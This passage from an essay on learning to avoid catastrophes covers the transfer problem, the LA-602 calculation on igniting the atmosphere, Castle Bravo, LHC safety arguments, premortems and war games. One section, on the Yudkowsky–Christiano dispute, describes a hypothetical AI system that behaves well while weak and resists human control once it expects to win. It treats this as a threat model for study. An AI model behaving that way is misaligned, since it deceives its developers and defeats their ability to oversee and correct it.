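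Burton argues more broadly that people should treat any global catastrophe as a possible part of a later existential one. For example, wars, poverty and climate change might create the conditions for an extreme act of terrorism. He does not want this to become a fixed rule. There are good reasons to prevent all such harms, but preventing some of them teaches people more about avoiding an existential catastrophe than preventing others. Thinning is an early stage of losing the ozone layer, so people who correct it learn how to avoid the loss. Relieving poverty might remove a motive for terrorism, but it teaches little about how to stop a weapon that terrorists might use.

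### When a small test misleads

The test on one netted tree gave the right answer because a bee's death depends on the poison that reaches that bee, and the number of other trees farmers spray makes little difference. But such a test would not reveal insects' resistance to pesticides, which develops when large numbers of insects meet the same poison over many generations. According to Morone and Woodhouse, houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after its introduction there. By the mid-1970s more than 300 species of pest had become resistant to at least one pesticide.

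Short tests can also miss harm that builds up. When farmers first used arsenic compounds, a few early tests correctly suggested that the compounds might damage the soil, but more reassuring results got more publicity. By the 1920s, some orchard soils contained up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive.

These are cases of the transfer problem: a lesson from a small case may not hold in a large one. For terminal failures the most worrying version is a danger that barely exists below some threshold. Nuclear chain reactions are a clear example. Suppose each splitting atom causes, on average, k others to split. If k is below 1, a single split leads to an expected total of:

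1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, and the reaction can keep going or grow until something stops it. In a pile of uranium, k increases with size because a smaller share of the neutrons escape through the surface. Someone who built a series of small piles and recorded only that nothing bad had happened might expect the next one to be harmless too.

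The physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a theory of the chain reaction and knew what to measure, so they did not have to rely on a record of harmless piles. As they added layers, they plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the threshold where the reaction would sustain itself, and used it to predict which layer would reach that threshold. Their small tests applied to the full-sized pile because the theory connected the two and the measurements changed gradually as the pile grew. Without such a theory, it is difficult to know whether a system that has produced a series of safe results is becoming safer or approaching a threshold.

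### The dispute over advanced AI

People who study advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether lessons from its smaller failures will carry over in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. The critical try is the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone if alignment has failed.

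Yudkowsky did not deny that developers can make many attempts with weaker systems, but he argued that success with those systems might not last. Some problems will not appear until a system is dangerous. Developers cannot train a system on mistakes that would kill them, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on the results holding in dangerous ones. For example, a system that would resist human control if it could win might cooperate for as long as it expected to lose. Developers testing it while it was weak would see good behaviour, but the reason for that behaviour would disappear once the system expected to win.

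Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. He expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments, including small-scale versions of the failures they fear, much as they do in other fields.

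Christiano conceded that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build a dangerous system, and that they have no clear way to tell which smaller failures are the right analogies. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but had less effect on its scientific difficulty. That distinction seems right, although institutions also decide which experiments scientists run and how long they have to run them.

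Both positions have had later defenders. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground but cannot bring it back for repairs after launch, and some probes have failed in ways the tests did not reveal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through society, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to its risks.

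AEI (2024), an American think tank, drew on *Searching for Safety* to criticize SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. This is a reasonable concern about the many AI errors that people can survive and correct, but it does not address Yudkowsky's argument, which is about an error that nobody survives. To rebut that argument, a critic would have to show that such an error is implausible or that earlier, survivable errors would give enough warning.

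When an AI system does something harmful in a test and its developers fix the cause, both sides can cite the result. Christiano's side can point out that the developers found a real problem in a weak system in time to correct it. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the developers had not foreseen the problem, and that the fix has only worked on a system too weak to defeat it. In terms of Hesse's table, the two sides may agree about every known likeness and difference between the weaker system and a stronger one, but disagree about whether what makes the weaker system behave well will still work in the stronger one.

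Researchers could make some progress by using each generation of systems to predict, in writing, how the next one will fail. A run of accurate predictions would support Christiano, and repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky. The two sides would still disagree about how much weight to give a good record, because if there is a threshold, the predictions could be accurate for every generation below it and wrong for the first one above it. The physicists in Chicago knew which quantity to plot as they approached their threshold, but AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent quantity.

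## Calculation in place of a dangerous experiment

The physicists in Chicago could build their pile one layer at a time and stop before it became dangerous. Others working on the atomic bomb worried that a nuclear explosion could start a runaway reaction in the air. They could not test this in small steps, and the first test might kill everyone, so they had to answer the question by calculation.

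### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that a nuclear explosion would heat the air far more than anything people had done before. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction could spread around the world.

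In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting. Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in the report LA-602.

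They compared two rates. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy because the nuclei pass heat to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes through the transparent air. The three physicists calculated a safety factor for each temperature:

energy lost to radiation / energy gained from fusion

If this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

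Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. The energy that fusion adds each second, per nucleus, is:

½ × N × σ × v × Q

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their average relative speed, and Q is the energy each fusion releases. The calculation used the full size of the nuclei for σ, as if every collision at high speed ended in fusion. It used a high value of Q for every reaction, including those that would release less energy.

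Even so, losses always exceeded gains. They were thousands of times greater at lower temperatures, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, which the report called "disquieting". The safety factor was lowest, about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees.

The factor of 1.6 was a worst case. Later measurements suggest that σ is at most about half the assumed value, which would double the factor to 3.2. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because the helium nuclei that carry much of the energy travel about that far before they stop. The first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with light. The report concluded that this would make a chain reaction in air impossible, even with far bigger bombs.

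Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more guarded on the last page of their report. They could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted more work on the question because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

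In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked what would make such a reaction spread. They found that the Earth's air and oceans could not sustain one under any circumstances. If the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite them.

The physicists were therefore right, but it is harder to say how good their reasons were when they tested the bomb in July 1945. LA-602 had not yet been written. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that October that the risks had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, and that during the test he worried only that a part he had helped to design would fail. He called the idea of atmospheric ignition "absolute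 nonsense". But Bethe (1946), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described public concern about the question as "very well taken".

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists for checking but criticises the conditions in which they did it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and people who wanted their country to have the bomb had a motive to conclude that it was safe. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was thorough enough.

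Their calculation also could not protect anyone from a less careful project elsewhere. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction would certainly stay under control. Heisenberg never gave him a final answer.

### Compton's "three in a million"

Popular accounts of this episode often cite a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton about it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance with humanity. Buck also reported a probability, but later writers disagree about what it was and what it meant.

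According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, nine times smaller, and writes that Compton's calculation came out slightly below it.

Neither number should be treated as an estimate of the risk. The energy-balance argument produces a ratio of losses to gains. Turning that ratio into a probability would require judging how likely the argument was to be wrong, which LA-602 does not do. Bethe said that Compton had not seen his calculations or Konopinski's. After a 1975 article revived the story, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

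Compton may still have had a limit in mind, and three in a million would not have been especially strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit would have allowed an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

### The reaction left out at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6, though accounts of the prediction range from 4 to 8. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

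The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers assumed that only the lithium-6 would contribute energy, but fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 as well, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

Ord argues that this should reduce confidence in the earlier calculation about the atmosphere. By 1954 the scientists knew more about fusion and had spent much longer on the problem, and they still made a serious error. He thinks people should demand less than a 1 percent chance of such a mistake when human extinction is at stake.

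The comparison is useful, but the two calculations were made for different purposes. Bravo's designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, which could turn out too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the danger, so many of their inputs could be wrong as long as the errors overstated the danger. Their upper limit could still hold even if nitrogen fused twice as readily as a physicist's best guess.

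Exaggerating every number on a list of reactions does not help if a reaction is missing from the list, which is what went wrong at Bravo. LA-602 considered several reactions besides nitrogen with nitrogen, including those involving protons and neutrons, and admitted that another way of burning might exist. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised the same difficulty before the underwater bomb test of 1946, writing that even the best human intellect could not imagine everything that might happen so far into new territory.

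Scientists can also disagree about which assumption is cautious. Ord describes a 1939 argument between Fermi and Leo Szilard over the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought it was conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Leaving an unproven reaction out of a calculation is conservative in Fermi's sense, but a calculation used to judge safety needs to be conservative in Szilard's sense.

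### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord had already worked on this problem with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. In *Probing the Improbable*, they imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, but a reader wants to know the chance of catastrophe overall. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the overall chance is the sum of the two cases:

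P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the report's own figure, P(not A) is the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose that the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that disaster would still be unlikely if it were flawed, again one in a thousand. Then:

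P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if a more refined calculation lowered the report's estimate to one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in a million. Lowering it would require making the argument itself more reliable.

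A flawed argument for an ordinary estimate could overstate the danger as easily as understate it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be far higher. For the same reason, correcting for a possible flaw in the argument makes almost no difference to a claimed risk of 10 percent.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg acknowledge that the formula also applies to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and people should take the report's figure at face value, the remaining 10 percent chance that they were right would raise the risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

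### How often careful arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg looked at how often experts make mistakes in other work. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions came from honest errors, and many flawed papers stay in print.

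They also used research on hospitals, where staff have a strong reason to get simple sums right. In a typical study, errors in drug charts affected about 5 percent of administrations, and 15 to 40 percent of these were dose errors. This gives a dose error rate of 1 to 2 percent. They expected risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and considered one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

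Small chances of error accumulate in a long argument. One analysis behind the safety report for the Brookhaven accelerator used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk from strange matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The paper divides the ways an argument can fail into three:

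- The calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- The model may leave out something important, like the lithium-7 at Castle Bravo.
- The underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat.

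Repeating the sums can catch an error in the calculation, but it would not have helped Kelvin.

These error rates are rough guides at best. The rate of dosing mistakes on a busy ward is weak evidence about how likely an error is in a physics paper that several teams have checked. Many errors also don't change the conclusion. If a safety argument has a margin of a million and correcting a mistake reduces it to half a million, the argument still works.

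### Whether a flaw would make disaster likely

The harder number to estimate is P(X|not A), which could itself be tiny. Finding a mistake in the proof that a bridge will stand does not mean that it will fall. In the example, with a claimed risk of one in a billion and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the result depends heavily on this number:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
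|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 in a billion |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in a billion |

Below about one in a million, then, the chance of a flaw hardly matters.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg accept that people have very little idea how likely disaster would be if a safety argument were flawed, so they ask how small that chance would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, they suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the total risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it overly bold to assume a chance that low without a substantive argument for it.

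That puts the burden of proof on the people running the experiment, which is reasonable when everyone's life is at stake. But it does not show that 0.15 percent is too low. If the safety argument fails, people should go back to what they would have believed without it, which depends on whether anyone can plausibly explain how the disaster would happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal.

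Teller had described a specific way a bomb could burn the atmosphere, through a reaction that physicists knew could release energy. Without a calculation, a sensible person in 1942 might have put the chance at several percent. A collider disaster required several speculative assumptions all to be true, so a much lower starting figure was defensible, though people could disagree about it by factors of a thousand. In either case, one way to reduce disagreement is to find a second argument that would still hold if the first failed.

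### Collisions that have already happened

Physicists built the safety case for the LHC this way. Some theories suggested that its collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. Two physicists had proposed using black holes from accelerators to test whether the radiation exists, so critics asked why the Earth's safety should depend on it.

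Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, which *Probing the Improbable* describes as layers, each covering the case where the one before it fails. They first showed that several theories predict that black holes would decay rapidly. They then considered what would happen if black holes did not decay, and compared the LHC with cosmic rays, particles from space that often strike the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce.

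*Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that ten years at the LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions. Over four billion years, cosmic rays have caused about 6 × 10²² collisions on Earth that were at least as energetic. This is equivalent to running the ten-year experiment about 600,000 times on Earth, and the equivalent figure for the Sun is about 7 billion. By the 3/n rule for clean records, the Earth's record alone would limit the risk of the whole programme to about 5 in a million, leaving aside Tegmark and Bostrom's worry about selection effects.

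This comparison has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so any black hole they create would fly on at nearly the speed of light. Two beams that meet head-on could create one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture. A fast black hole with an electric charge would still stop inside the Earth, so the planet's survival is evidence against that danger. But a fast one without a charge could pass straight through, so it doesn't rule out danger from a slow one.

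The second argument is therefore that a black hole unable to decay probably could not shed its charge either. The third covers black holes that could shed their charge but not decay. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even an uncharged black hole. If such black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers can see old ones. In the remaining versions of the theory, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first.

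As with the barriers at nuclear plants, having several arguments helps only if they don't all share a weakness. The LHC arguments are fairly different, since one relies on quantum theory and another on observations of stars, but they have some assumptions in common. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), published by CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, notes that its comparisons with cosmic rays assume special relativity. This is a safe assumption by most standards, and physicists have tested it at similar speeds.

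The review also notes that its estimate of the number of cosmic-ray collisions would be too high if the particles were all heavy nuclei instead of protons. If they were all iron, the estimate would have to be divided by about 56. That would reduce the Earth's 600,000 repetitions to a little more than 10,000, which would weaken the argument but not overturn it.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) is more critical of how CERN presented its conclusions. CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on evaporation, while the 2008 review relied almost entirely on cosmic rays. A CERN committee then called the result "proof" that the collider was safe, although Giddings and Mangano's argument ultimately depended on eight white dwarfs. The change was an improvement, because observed stars are a better basis than evaporation, which has not been observed. But CERN had kept its conclusion while replacing the main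 reason for it, so it should have been careful about calling the new reason proof.

In spoken remarks reported by *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure must assume that the physics is right, because no human argument is reliable enough to support such a low number as the overall risk.

The LHC has since run for years without harm, but a clean record does little to distinguish a small risk from none, so people have to judge a safety argument by examining its reasoning.

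Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend having separate groups repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" argue that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. Ord thinks the Manhattan Project could have done both without breaking secrecy. The three also suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

Calculation works best in physics, where a few well-tested laws apply equally to a laboratory, a star and the Earth's atmosphere. Calculations about pandemics or wars depend on how people and governments will behave, and nobody has comparable laws for that behavior. People can still work through in detail how such a disaster might unfold, even when they cannot calculate its probability.

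## Imagined failures in thought experiments, scenarios and exercises

Someone who imagines a pandemic makes no new observations and draws only on what they already know or assume, so it isn't obvious how they could learn anything from it. Philosophers have argued about this for more than a century, mostly with examples from physics.

### How a thought experiment can teach

In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a loop of evenly spaced balls hanging over a triangular block with one steep side and one gentle side. The gentle side is longer, so more balls rest on it. If either side pulled harder, the loop would start to turn. But each ball would take the place of the one ahead, so the arrangement would never change and the loop would turn for ever. Stevin thought this absurd and concluded that the two sides balance. Without building anything, he had worked out how the force needed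 to hold a weight on a slope depends on the steepness.

The physicist Ernst Mach thought that Stevin had drawn on instinctive knowledge. People have seen so many heavy things come to rest that a loop turning by itself seems wrong to them, even if they have never stated a rule about it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler, who has defended a related view since the 1990s, argues that picturing a particular case can bring out knowledge people have not yet put into words, and that a written argument cannot always do this.

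John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that thought experiments are ordinary arguments with picturesque details. Stevin's argument is that an unbalanced loop would move perpetually, perpetual motion is impossible, and so the loop must balance. The balls and the block help a reader follow the reasoning but add no support to it. If two thought experiments lead to opposite conclusions, checking their premises may settle the matter, but picturing them again will not.

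In Norton's view, an imagined catastrophe deserves only as much trust as its premises, however vivid it is. Edward Teller imagined that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists could check this idea because they could turn it into a calculation.

Mach and Gendler give more credit to the imagination of experienced people. A nurse asked to picture the worst night the ward could have may realise that both people who can work the spare ventilator are on the same shift. Nobody had written that down, and no list of premises would have included it. But the nurse draws on years of working on wards, and nobody has comparable experience of human extinction. Instincts also fail in unfamiliar conditions. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in a month and about a million in two, which few people would guess by picturing it.

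The two views are fairly compatible in practice. People can use imagination to find a possible failure, especially in the parts of a disaster that resemble their ordinary work, and then write it out as an argument that others can criticize.

### Burton's "error without trial"

Burton goes further and proposes learning from imagined disasters that are false. He calls this "error without trial" and describes it as a cousin of the thought experiment. He takes the idea from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that a proposition, even a false one, can draw people's attention and feelings towards a new possibility. Whitehead did not think that judging propositions true or false was their main use.

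Burton therefore wants researchers to search myths, religion and fiction about the end of humanity, from ancient flood stories to *Planet of the Apes*. He thinks it quite likely that none of them will fully match a real catastrophe. For example, an ancient myth may be no help in designing a defence against self-copying machines, but it might help people who want to create a powerful global institution see how that institution could become oppressive.

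An important gap in the proposal is that a false story, unlike a failed trial, has no bad results to show people which ideas to drop. A reader can go on believing the misleading parts along with the useful ones. Burton says nobody should expect to know the benefits of this research in advance, and that it would at least be cheap. That is a reason to try it, but it does not help anyone choose between stories.

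Stories may also mislead, because people who learn about catastrophe from fiction will probably hear too much about sudden disasters and too little about gradual ones. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, discuss the myth of the great flood, whose earliest written versions are more than 4,000 years old. In the myth, an outside force nearly destroys the world in a single event because of human faults, and one person who was warned survives by building a boat. Beard and Hobson see the same pattern in modern fears about an AI built in haste and in hopes of surviving a nuclear winter in a bunker. A disaster could also grow slowly out of blameless human behaviour, but they admit that this makes a worse story.

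### Reagan and *WarGames*

In at least one well-documented case, a fictional story led to a useful discovery. On 4 June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts a simulation of nuclear war, which officers mistake for a real attack. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

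In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy on the security of government telecommunications and computers. It gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian systems, which Congress reduced in 1987 because of concerns about privacy and military control.

Although fictional, the story was useful because it led Reagan to ask a question, which Vessey's staff answered by examining real systems. Using fiction to find questions and other evidence to answer them may therefore fill the gap in Burton's proposal.

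However, the film drew on expert knowledge. According to Kaplan, its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned about the weaknesses of networked computers in 1967. Through the film, this knowledge reached someone with the power to act on it sixteen years later. Real events may also have contributed to the directive. In 1983, a group of teenagers from Milwaukee broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos laboratory. The film would have been a harder test of error without trial if no expert had already recognised the danger.

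### Making a past event worse

Imagined failures are easier to check when they start from a real event. *Episodic future thinking and episodic counterfactual thinking* (2013) defines a downward counterfactual as imagining that an event had a worse outcome than it did. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, recommends searching for such outcomes systematically. After a bad event, people mostly think about how it could have gone better, so they rarely explore worse outcomes.

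The search starts with a past disaster, near-miss or minor incident. The analyst looks for a small, realistic change that would have made the outcome worse, then starts from that worse version and looks for another change. The analyst repeats this until the outcome is extreme or they can find no further plausible change, and then estimates how likely each change was. This is a practical way to explore the possible histories that March, Sproull and Tamuz described.

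In April 1979, for example, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of whom had been in a narrow zone downwind. If the wind had blown towards the city centre, many more people might have died, but the outbreak would still have ended because anthrax very rarely spreads from person to person. A second change is to suppose that the leak had involved a contagious disease, and a third is to suppose that there was no vaccine for it. These three changes turn a local accident into a possible global one and raise two questions that officials can investigate: which laboratories work with contagious agents, and how well their filters work.

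If each of the three changes had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the worst version would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance. But the third change depends on whether a laboratory works with a certain disease. Unlike the wind in the first change, this doesn't vary from day to day, so an analyst can find out instead of guessing.

Imagining failures can produce real warnings. In December 1994 hijackers seized an Air France airliner in Algiers, and French police stormed it on the ground at Marseille. Investigators suspected the hijackers had planned to blow it up over Paris or crash it into the Eiffel Tower. An analyst who imagined the police failing would have thought of an airliner being used as a missile, nearly seven years before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

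Like the foam strikes before the loss of Columbia, that hijacking is easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) found that knowing an outcome made people judge it to have been more likely, and that they were largely unaware of this effect. They also overestimated what they would have known without being told. The search also needs a past event to start from, so it is less useful for a danger without precedent.

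### The premortem

A team with a new plan has no history to make worse, but its members can pretend that the plan has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein (2003), in *The Pre-Mortem*, set out a procedure for this that takes about an hour. With the details he added in a 2007 article, it works as follows:

1. The team members learn the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely. In Klein's version the leader pretends to see this in a crystal ball, which does not show why it happened.
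3. Working alone, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness or office politics.
4. The members take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all.
5. The manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The third step can bring out knowledge that people already have, because the procedure gives them permission to be pessimistic. Klein describes a premortem for a military software project in which someone who had been silent in earlier discussions said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

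Many guides, including the Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, cite a figure of 30 percent to support the premortem. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote in 2007 that they had found a 30 percent increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But Collins's *The premortem* points out that people in the study gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, and that the study did not assess how good the reasons were. A team that lists more reasons may therefore still miss the one that matters.

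The 1989 study is also weaker support for the crystal ball than it appears. Mitchell and her colleagues varied an event's timing and certainty separately, and found that certainty made the difference. Pretending to look back from the future may therefore be unnecessary, as long as the leader presents the plan's failure as certain.

Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full method in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an H1N1 influenza outbreak. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) lists the five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, and a control. The premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

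This experiment measured confidence, and nobody carried out the plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The leader's announcement that the plan has failed is not evidence that it will, so a team should become less confident only if its members hear reasons they had not already considered. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found the same drop in confidence among 53 students who reviewed a university's plan for a security breach, but also did not test whether the students' new opinion was more accurate.

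A better test would use a plan whose actual problems are known, and Gallop and Bischoff came close to this in 2016. According to Collins, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and the others brainstormed. The scenario came from a real project, so an expert panel could check whether each team had found the serious problems that the project's planners had missed. The panel did not know which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the problems the planners had missed.

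This is the most encouraging result for the premortem, though it comes from only about twenty teams and one project. In another experiment, with 111 auditors from a large accounting firm, Trotman and colleagues found that the premortem produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming.

People do not always act on the problems they foresee. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that spent a year making computer games. Each team identified an average of 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs.

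*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and no more likely to take action to improve their results. The participants worked alone on personal tasks, so the effect may be smaller in a team whose members can challenge excuses. It is still a serious concern for anyone planning against a catastrophe, because planners can easily blame an imagined catastrophe on another country, which leaves them with nothing to do.

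### Exercises and war games

In a premortem, people list what they think would go wrong. An exercise requires them to make decisions as the imagined disaster unfolds, which can reveal problems nobody would have listed. For instance, two agencies may each believe the other will close the airports, and discover the misunderstanding only when it is time to close them.

The organisers of an exercise first choose a plan to test and write a scenario that will strain it. They assign roles, usually the ones people hold in real life. During the exercise they release information in stages, such as a rise in hospital admissions or a false rumour, and the players must decide what to do based only on what they have been told so far. Observers record the decisions and delays. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong, and the organisers list the lessons and assign someone to deal with each one. In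 a tabletop exercise the players only talk, while in a field exercise they also move people and equipment.

A war game adds an opponent who is trying to win. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent partly solves this problem by thinking of some of those things. In 2002 the American military held a large war game called Millennium Challenge, in which the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank sixteen American ships.

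The organisers refloated the ships and continued with tighter limits on what Van Riper could do, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part in later stages. But the limits prevented more surprises like those that had just made the game informative.

It is hard to measure how much exercises help. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a World Health Organization tabletop exercise held in the Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia. In three of the countries, high proportions of participants rated it as well designed and useful for improving preparedness, and participants in Lebanon gave similar feedback in words. To find out whether the exercise actually improved preparedness, researchers would need to compare how places with and without such exercises handled a later outbreak.

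### Hazards that nobody lists

Even careful, structured imagination misses many risks. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) tested two such methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, went through the same chart of the service's work. One group asked "what if" questions about each step for two hours and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours rating every way each step could fail and found 72.

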